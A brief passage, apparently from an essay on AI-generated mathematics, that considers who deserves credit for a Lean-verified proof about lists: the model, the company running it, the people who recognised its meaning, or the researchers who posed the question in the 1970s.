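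This also makes credit harder to assign, and checking a proof in Lean does not settle who deserves it. For the result about lists, one could credit the model that wrote the proof, the company that ran it, the two people who recognised what it meant, or the researchers who posed the question in the 1970s.
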